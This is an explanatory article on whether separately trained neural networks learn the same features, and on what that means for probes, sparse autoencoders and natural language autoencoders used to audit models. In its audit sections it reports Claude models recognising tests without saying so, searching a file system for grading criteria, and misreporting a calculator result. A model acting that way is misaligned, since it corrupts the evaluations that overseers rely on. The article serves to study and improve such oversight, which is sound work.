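# Which interpretability and auditing plans depend on different AI models learning the same features

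## What would it mean for different networks to learn the same features?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. It exists because engineers know how a network was trained but not what it learned. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, adjusting these millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit its training data. Researchers have spent years working out parts of what particular networks learned. They use the term universality when discussing whether those findings also hold for other networks, trained separately. This matters because companies replace their models every few months, and some plans for checking new models for dangerous traits assume that catalogues and detectors built on old ones will still work.

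### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model studied in *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the vector has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

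A feature is an internal representation of a concept or property, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the network's activation space. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-studied example from image recognition, curve detectors, which are units that fire when a curved edge appears at a particular angle. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts a direction as a feature only if it correlates with the concept and pushing the activation along it changes the network's behaviour in the way the concept would suggest.

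Individual neurons, each one entry in the vector, are an obvious place to look for features, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. Each neuron is then involved in representing many features. Barez and colleagues class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

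The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for undoing the mixture. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that input. Bricken and colleagues computed the strengths with a single layer, fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. In an invented example, the sum for the word "bank" in a sentence about mortgages might include 5.2 times a finance direction and 1.9 times a direction for institutions, with thousands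 of other strengths at zero. Real sums have more nonzero terms, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) puts the number of active features in the hundreds, out of 10,000 to 100,000.

The learned list of features is called a feature dictionary, and it often includes a written description of each entry. Researchers choose its length. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the same 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, and focused on a run with 4,096. The dictionary's length affects which features it contains. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a single "bank" entry in a short dictionary can split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a longer one.

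A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a car detector that responds to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. Language models also have circuits. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first represents "Texas" internally and then uses that representation to produce "Austin". The researchers could manipulate this intermediate step.

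A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a network's activations. A linear probe computes w·x + c from the activations x and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero. Researchers fit w and c to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. A probe can succeed even when the layer it reads has no corresponding feature. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image model with a dog-head detector. The layer before the detector has no dog-head feature, but a probe trained there will find a "dog" direction by adding up that layer's snout, fur and eye detectors. So a probe that works on two networks shows that both contain the information, though possibly in different forms.

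### From convergent learning to a speculative claim

Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked this question in roughly its present form in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four copies of an image-recognition network on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. The four networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The researchers then showed the same images to pairs of networks and matched each neuron in one network to the neuron in the other whose activity correlated best with it.

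Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, but others had none with a correlation above 0.5. The share of neurons without such a counterpart rose from 17% in the first layer to 37% in the second, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

Li and colleagues saw that when a neuron has no counterpart in a second network, that network may have failed to learn what the neuron detects, or it may have learned it but spread it across its neurons differently. They imagined one network that covers the variety of human faces with six filters and another that covers the same variety with five. Any one-to-one pairing leaves one of the six filters without a match, though both networks have learned equally much about faces. To test for this, they predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that favored using few neurons.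 An average of 4.7 neurons was enough in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks share small subspaces (flat slices of the activation space, such as planes), but that the individual neurons spanning them differ. The predictions were poor from the third layer on, and the researchers could not say why.

Five years later, *Zoom In* called this idea "universality", the term most interpretability researchers now use, though it has a different, precise meaning in physics. In the paper, Olah's group, then at OpenAI, made three "speculative claims" about neural networks. The first was that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

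They had little evidence for the third claim, and they described that evidence as anecdotal. Curve detectors, and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, had turned up in several image models of different designs, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The group also set a standard that correlation studies do not meet. A researcher should first establish what a feature is, then show that the same feature forms in many models. For circuits, the researcher should also show that the same pattern of weights connects the features in each model. Correlation is not enough because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies are different features but will correlate strongly across ordinary photographs.

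Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability research could continue without universality but would become a different kind of research. They compared it to biology in a world where every species had its own unrelated set of organelles, and asked whether anyone would still study cells in general. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few models that were especially important to society and "hope they stop changing every year". In intermediate cases, some lessons would carry over and others would "need to be learned from scratch".

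By 2023 Olah leaned towards optimism about universality. *Interpretability Dreams* calls it likely that universality is true to at least some extent, and describes each universal feature as "a stable foothold in the future models we study". Understanding a feature in today's model would then help researchers understand later models, provided the feature recurs in them.

### Strong, partial and weak universality

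The promise depends on how much recurs, and three claims of different strength go by the one name.

- Strong universality is the claim that independently trained networks learn largely the same individual features and circuits, matching one to one.
- Partial universality is the claim that some features and circuits recur across networks and others do not.
- Weak universality is the claim that networks share coarser structure, such as subspaces, geometry or a family of algorithms, but not individual features. Geometry here means the pattern of distances between activations: which inputs lie close together and which far apart.

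Even the strong claim does not require two networks to use the same coordinates. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a shared channel called the residual stream. This channel has no preferred set of axes. Rotating every activation in it, and adjusting the weights that read and write them to match, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so two networks could have identical features that point in different numerical directions. To compare features despite this, researchers give both networks the same inputs, then either correlate the features' strengths or learn a map from one activation space to the other.

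In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) use two terms instead of three. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. This is close to the strong claim above, though "all" is stricter than "largely". Weak universality is the claim that networks share common principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. This corresponds to the family of algorithms in the weak claim above, but doesn't cover shared subspaces or shared geometry. They have no separate term for partial recurrence, though they suggest something close to it. After finding evidence for the weak version and against the strong one in small networks trained on algebra, they suggest that there might be a periodic table of features from which each network learns only some, in which case two networks' features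 would partly overlap.

For Chughtai and colleagues, the choice of research programme depends on whether universality holds. If it does, insights from small models that people can analyse by hand will transfer to the large models in use. If it does not, effort should move to automated methods that work directly on the large models.

Researchers still use "weak" and "strong" universality in different senses. Barez and colleagues use "weak" for shared algorithms and "strong" for internal representations that converge on a common form. They note that the evidence for the strong version usually comes from representational similarity scores, which recent studies have found fragile. Many of these scores compare whole layers and are, by design, unaffected by rotation. Two networks can therefore score high without sharing any individual feature, so a high score supports only weak universality in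 the sense given here. A reader who sees that "strong universality" has some support could easily think that features match one to one.

Partial universality is the easiest of the three to defend because it is true whether 5% or 95% of features recur. For the same reason, it is the hardest to use without numbers. A safety team that wants to find a feature for deception in a new model needs to know whether that particular feature recurs, which the team can't learn from an average over the whole dictionary.

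### How different are the networks, and what matches?

The meaning of a finding about universality depends partly on how different the compared networks are. A base model and its fine-tuned copies are the most similar, because they start from the same trained weights. Networks that share a design and training data but start from different random seeds are less similar. Networks of different sizes or architectures differ more, and models from different developers may differ in all of these ways as well as in their training data.

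The other part is what matches: single features, the subspaces they span, the overall geometry, or the algorithm. Claims about universality tend to cover a wide range of networks but compare them only coarsely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists reports of similar representations across random seeds, widths, architectures, datasets, training objectives and even between vision and language. But most of the underlying studies compare whole layers, so they provide little evidence about whether a dictionary can be reused entry by entry.

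Wang and colleagues measured individual features while varying the networks step by step. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and on a Mamba model of similar size, which passes information between tokens by a different mechanism. They ran a million tokens through both models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose strength correlated best with its own.

| What changed | Average best correlation |
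|---|---|
| Only the random seed of the SAE, on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| The random seed of the Pythia model | 0.725 |
| The architecture, Pythia to Mamba | 0.681 |

A random baseline with the same number of features and the same sparsity had a 99% chance of averaging below 0.196, so chance does not explain the matches. In the first row, the network is unchanged, yet the average match is only 0.806. Taken at face value, retraining the dictionary accounts for about three-fifths of the total shortfall from a perfect 1, and changing the architecture adds only 0.044. A missing match between two dictionaries is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that two networks learned different things.

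Whether two networks have learned the same thing can also depend on the level of description. Small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) solve it with visibly different circuits, which researchers have named the clock and the pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can run the same search procedure with different data structures. On this view, one researcher could correctly conclude that the networks differ by comparing their circuits, while another could correctly conclude that they agree by comparing their algorithms.

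Two models can share some aspects of a circuit and not others. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of two models that process computer code, found that the task determines which concepts get circuitry of their own, and that this carries over from one model to the other. The layers where the processing happens, and the way the circuits build up over those layers, did not carry over. Two models are too few to show what caused the difference, but the results suggest that whether circuits are universal is at least three questions, which are useful to ask separately.

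### One plane, two dictionaries

A small calculation shows how far apart two of these answers can be. Suppose that two networks represent whether a text is about medicine and whether it is a question, and that both place this information in a plane. Suppose also that a researcher has already mapped one activation space onto the other, so that each text lands on the same point in both. The first dictionary has the directions

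a₁ = (1, 0), "medical", and a₂ = (0, 1), "question".

The second has the same axes turned by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (0.71, 0.71), "medical question", and b₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), "question outside medicine".

Suppose a text is at the point (1, 3), so it is slightly medical and plainly a question. In the first dictionary, it is 1·a₁ + 3·a₂, and in the second, it is 2.83·b₁ + 1.41·b₂. Both sums give exactly (1, 3), and either dictionary can represent every other point in the plane just as exactly if the strengths may be negative.

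Researchers usually compare individual entries by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The closest pairs here are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71. A researcher who counts two features as shared when their cosine exceeds 0.9, which allows an angle of about 26 degrees, finds that the dictionaries have no features in common, even though their subspace is identical. With a threshold of 0.7, every feature has a match, but a₂ matches b₁ and b₂ equally well.

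Rotating the second dictionary back by 45 degrees would line up the arrows, but the features still wouldn't match. The same text would no longer map to the same point, and "medical question" would still fire on different texts from "medical". A researcher can, however, rebuild the missing direction from the second dictionary, since a₁ equals 0.71·b₁ − 0.71·b₂. This could allow a linear probe for medical text to be transferred. The researcher could not simply move the written label on a₁ to an entry in the second dictionary, because no entry there means the same thing.

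The mismatch can get worse with more dimensions. In a shared 16-dimensional space, one set of axes can be rotated so that each of its axes has a cosine of ±0.25 with every axis in the other set, and again neither dictionary loses any information.

Whether real dictionaries come out rotated like this depends on the data. If most texts are either medical or questions but seldom both, the first dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty. A purely medical text at (1, 0) needs a total strength of 1 in that dictionary and 1.41 in the rotated one, so the penalty will push both SAEs towards the same axes. If the texts are spread evenly in every direction, the penalty is the same for every rotation, and the random seed determines which one each SAE learns. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the data determines at least some axes. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with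 a correlation above 0.95, far closer than two randomly rotated dictionaries would produce.

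## Which plans need shared features, and which do not?

Suppose a safety team has a probe that detects deception in last year's model and wants one for this year's. The team could copy the probe's weights across, or it could keep only the labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers and fit a new probe to them. Only copying requires both models to represent deception along the same direction, though people might call either approach "reusing the probe". Such plans differ in what the team carries over from the old model, what it refits on the new one, and what fails if the two models' features differ.

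| What the team does | What it carries over | What it refits | What fails if the features differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the old probe unchanged | The probe's weights | Nothing | Scores stop tracking deception |
| Maps an old feature dictionary onto the new model, using anchor texts (unlabelled texts that both models process) | Directions and their written descriptions | A map between the two activation spaces | Descriptions end up on directions that mean something else |
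| Fits a new probe to the old examples | Examples and labels | The whole probe | Nothing, if a probe can still read the property somewhere in the new model |
| Trains a new dictionary | The training recipe | The whole dictionary | Nothing, though someone has to describe the entries again |

If a dictionary suits the new model badly, it will reconstruct the model's activations badly, and the team can measure that. A copied probe can fail unnoticed, because it returns a score for every answer whatever the new model's features are. If the scores stay low, the team can't tell whether the new model is honest or the probe has stopped working. Labelled examples from the new model would show which is true, but a team with enough of them could simply fit a new probe.

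### Tools built on the model under study

Auditors depend least on universality when they build their tools on the model they are examining. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into readable text, is an example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one as follows:

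1. They run text through the model under study, the target, and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the target, the activation verbalizer, takes one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the activation reconstructor, reads the description without access to the activation and produces a vector as its guess.
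4. The researchers adjust the reconstructor to bring its guesses closer to the originals. They also use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to favour descriptions that lead to close guesses.

The reasoning is that if a reader can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must hold much of what the activation holds. To measure success, the researchers compute the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

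FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstructor's output and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always using the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

Plain copies of the target don't work well at first, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give another model, Claude Opus 4.5, many snippets of text and ask it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet breaks off. They then fine-tune both copies on these guesses. This warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4 before reinforcement learning begins.

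One example is a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 has written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentions a rabbit. To test whether the model was using this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between them to Opus 4.6's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". So the description had captured, though imperfectly, something the model used.

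By the test above, an NLA depends very little on shared features. The team reuses code, prompts and grading instructions, but refits both halves of the tool for each target, starting from the target's own weights. An NLA for Opus 4.6 could therefore still work even if Opus 4.6 shared no features with any earlier model. The team takes only the guesses for the warm start from another model, though these do matter.

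### What the NLA found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used an NLA while testing Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, calls the tool by an earlier name, "activation oracle".

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model switched to it. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, then searched for such examples and found them.

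In another case, the testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Features related to deception had raised the possibility that it was lying on purpose. A trace of the computation suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer more than on the calculator's. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only from the misreported answer onwards. This is more consistent with the model detecting the mismatch after answering than with it planning to deceive.

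The NLA also produced evidence that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of this on 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These rates are useful for comparison but are not probabilities, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one description mentioned a test. A different sample size would have given different rates. On a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed openly, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

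### Fresh for each model, reused within it

A company trains a base model on a large body of text and then post-trains it into an assistant, saving snapshots along the way. Anthropic's system cards show that the company has usually built its white-box tools, which read a model's internals, on a snapshot of the model being studied.

The practice goes back at least to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. Anthropic trained an SAE on one post-training snapshot and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. For Opus 4.6, it trained a new SAE on a post-training snapshot and an NLA on an early one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes another new SAE and a new verbalizer trained from an earlier version of the model.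 For Claude Mythos 5, in June, Anthropic trained probes for dishonesty, evaluation awareness and other concerns, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

The record is less clear for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This shows that Anthropic looked inside the model, but not whether it trained new tools to do so.

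Anthropic mostly reused a list of things to look for from one model to the next. For both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it started with concepts such as deception and distress, generated pairs of texts that differed in the concept, and searched the new model's dictionary for features that responded to the difference. Anthropic therefore didn't have to assume that the deception feature in one model matched the deception feature in the previous one. In Mythos Preview, it found a feature that it labelled "strategic manipulation", which became active while the model searched a file system for the grading criteria for its task.

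Even when researchers reuse a method from another model, they need to check its results. To find directions for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Anthropic took the difference in activations between a prompt that described a test and one that didn't. It tried four such pairs of prompts, all of which had seemed reasonable in advance. Suppressing one of the resulting directions led to moderately more misbehaviour in automated audits, while suppressing the others had much smaller effects.

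Within a single model's training, though, Anthropic did reuse its tools. It trained the Sonnet 4.5 SAE on one snapshot and applied it to others, including the final model, and it kept using the Opus 4.6 NLA on snapshots later than the one it came from. This reuse requires some features to recur, but only across snapshots that share most of their training. The same probably applies to the Mythos 5 probes, since the model's weights kept changing while the probes ran. For Mythos Preview, the conclusions also had to carry over, because Anthropic ran its white-box analyses on various early versions. It warned that the behaviour of those versions might not represent that of the final model.

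The evidence that such tools transfer is encouraging but coarse. For the SAEs of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots. For NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model but say they did not study it carefully. An average over all activations can easily hide the loss of one feature, and a rare feature that appears late in training is what an auditor would most want to find. Suppose that late training creates a new feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens. An SAE trained earlier that misses the feature entirely loses 0.0005% of the total variance, which is too little to notice.

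The main Sonnet 4.5 result has better support. Anthropic found that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" had become much more active on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. This increase could have been an artefact if the feature's meaning had drifted between snapshots. Drift is a less likely explanation, though, because activations hardly changed on ordinary documents and the model also said more often that it was in a test.

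### When a tailor-made tool is wrong

A tool that doesn't need universality can still be unreliable. One group of researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test how much NLAs depend on the guesses in the warm start. They trained one NLA normally and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. For example, a text about Latin American textile art came with the claim that the craft had started in Portuguese fishing villages.

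| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, though almost none of its descriptions were true. Training also made the normal NLA's descriptions less truthful. So the reconstruction score, which training improves, does not show whether the descriptions are true.

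Part of the explanation may be that a few accurate words provide most of the useful information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to invent everything else, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that last word reached an FVE of 0.67. Training does remove padding. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, it disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 of about 780 training steps. That sentence wasted space because it was always the same, but a false sentence that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor, which only has to learn how the variations correspond to the text.

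This was a small model with a small training set, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 does better. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme are true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. But its FVE of 0.61 is lower than that of either Qwen NLA. All these accuracy figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors care about what the model suspects or intends, and nobody has known answers to check those claims against.

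Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means, as they did with the faulty training data. They also don't treat a description of deception as proof of deception. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that NLA text on its own shows that the model associates a situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

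### A catalogue for every network, and a search to redirect

A single catalogue of features valid for all networks, the "periodic table" that Olah's group imagined, would need far more universality. For each new model, a safety team would reuse the features, their descriptions and the judgement about which ones signal danger, refitting at most a map between activation spaces. That requires something close to strong universality, because the feature for deception might not recur even if most others did. A more capable model may also have concepts that no earlier model had, which a catalogue compiled from earlier models would not include.

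In 2022, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed a method he calls retargeting the search. He expects a sufficiently capable AI system to contain a general-purpose search process, a component that can take in many different goals and look for ways to achieve them. He also expects the system to have internal concepts that correspond to human ones. Researchers would find the concept they want the system to aim at, such as human values or obedience to instructions, find where the search process reads its goal, and write the concept there.

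The proposal carries nothing over from an old model, because researchers would look for the search process and the concept in each new network. It does need a *human* concept to recur across networks. This requirement is narrower than the catalogue's, since one concept could be enough, but the match has to be closer. A monitor that flags deception can be useful with a rough match, since it only has to do better than chance. A powerful search aimed at a rough match for human values would look for whatever scores highest on the rough version, even where that differs from human values.

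The expectation that human concepts recur in AI systems rests on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the physical world can be summarized well in certain ways, people's everyday concepts are largely these summaries, and a wide range of other minds would arrive at them too. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are nearly all that matters to anything far away, so any system that must predict the effects of gases would benefit from representing these three properties.

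Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have given part of this a mathematical form. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The bias of a coin comes close. Let X₁ be a thousand flips and X₂ another thousand. Once you know the bias, knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂, and you can estimate the bias well from either one.

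Suppose a person uses a summary Λ that satisfies mediation, and a network uses a summary Λ′ that satisfies redundancy, so that Λ′ = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so g₁(X₁) and g₂(X₂) are too. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so Λ determines Λ′. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the person and the network have the same information and differ only in how they label it. Real cases like the coin satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell have versions of the result for such cases.

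The argument is sound but covers less than the proposal needs. It assumes that a natural latent exists for the subject, and that the person and the network assign the same probabilities to the same X₁ and X₂. It also leaves open how a network stores the information. One network could represent the coin's bias along a single direction while another spreads it over a curved surface, and the theorem would hold for both. So even if the hypothesis is true, a probe or dictionary entry might not transfer from one network to another.

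Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from outside the mathematics. Children learn what "dog" means from a handful of examples, even though those examples also fit a vast number of other categories. This suggests that people divide up the world in similar ways before they learn the words. The hypothesis would also predict the curve detectors that recur across image models. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, of Google DeepMind, proved that an agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Two such agents would have to agree on a good deal. However, the proof takes the variables in the causal model as given, and the hypothesis is about which variables a mind would choose.

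One argument against it is that networks sometimes succeed by using patterns that people can't see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, then at MIT, made changes to photographs that were too slight for people to notice but caused a classifier to misidentify the objects in them. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs, using the incorrect labels. It classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible patterns carried information about the objects. Human concepts may also reflect human eyesight, memory and needs as much as the structure of the world, and different summaries may be more useful to a system with other senses and more computing power.

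The hypothesis is most convincing for things such as gases and dogs, which leave many separate traces in the world. It is less convincing for human values, because people disagree about them and they may depend heavily on accidents of evolution and culture. A network could also have a clear concept of what people approve of, which is easier to learn from text, but a poor concept of what is good for them. Wentworth's other assumption may also be wrong, because a capable network might have many overlapping habits instead of a separate search process with a slot for a goal.

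### What it costs to start again

If building separate tools for each model avoids these problems, the case for reusing tools has to be that it saves computation and storage. The savings can be large. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a set of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, one of those models, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. But that work produced SAEs of several sizes at every layer of two models, and an auditor can manage with far fewer. Anthropic's audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each relied mainly on an SAE at a single layer.

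Labelling features has become cheap when a language model does it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. One feature in the Sonnet 4.5 dictionary is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably has more than a million entries. At EleutherAI's rates, a million descriptions would cost between about $900 and $5,700. A person who spent five minutes checking each one would need about 83,000 hours, or some 40 working years.

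Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end chips. That is 576 chip-hours, or roughly $1,700 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. Training one for a frontier model costs far more, and running an NLA takes a lot of compute for a model of any size. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens means generating 5 million, whereas a linear probe needs only one weighted sum per activation. This is why, for Mythos 5, Anthropic could run probes on every transcript but used the NLA only on those that the probes or other checks had flagged.

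Time may be a tighter limit than money. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview. Training even the NLA for Gemma-3-27B would have taken longer than that, not counting the time needed to check whether its descriptions were any good. Tools from an earlier snapshot are available immediately. A dictionary whose important entries people had already tested would save even more time, because the slow part is finding out which entries to trust. But it would save that time only if the entries kept their meaning in the new model, so reuse is most useful where it depends most on universality.

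Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has responded by trying to rely on fewer assumptions. In March 2025 it scaled back its work on SAEs after finding that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. In December it announced a broader shift to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team would focus on concrete safety problems instead of making the complete reverse-engineering of networks its main aim. It would measure progress on tasks with a checkable result and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or fitting a probe.

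Most of these methods don't reuse features from earlier models. A team can question a new model or fit a new probe to it in an afternoon, and it loses little if the model's features differ from the previous model's. But the team gives up the chance to accumulate knowledge about features from one model to the next. It also still assumes that methods that worked on today's models will work on their successors, and a probe recipe can fail on a new model even when the team refits every weight.

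## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

A catalogue of features saves work on a new model only if the same features recur in that model. Researchers usually test this by training an SAE on each of two networks and looking for matching entries in the two dictionaries. But as the first section showed, two dictionaries can differ even when the networks don't. It is therefore easiest to start with two SAEs trained on the same network.

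### One network, measured twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random initial weights differed.

Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine. They did this once for the weights that detect each feature and once for the features' directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this standard. The figure was 30% for the 131,000-feature SAEs they trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

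Some of the features without a match were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its written description predicted well where it would fire. The feature paired with it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. An auditor who trains a single SAE could easily miss a feature that another random seed would have found.

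They also warn that a good match between two SAEs from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection is weaker evidence than it looks. Google DeepMind started every SAE in the collection from the same random seed, which may partly explain the match.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature reappears:

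p̂ᵢ = (number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to feature i) / 95

About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer. The average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs.

Stable features contribute more than unstable ones to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features and measured how much this damaged the reconstruction, and how much it damaged GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. Unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the unstable ones still did far less harm. The two kinds of feature also differ in content. Automated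 descriptions use the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features but only 11% of stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% of unstable features but 32% of stable ones.

This is reassuring about typical features, but not about a rare feature that indicates deception, because such a feature would look unimportant on any measure of average reconstruction.

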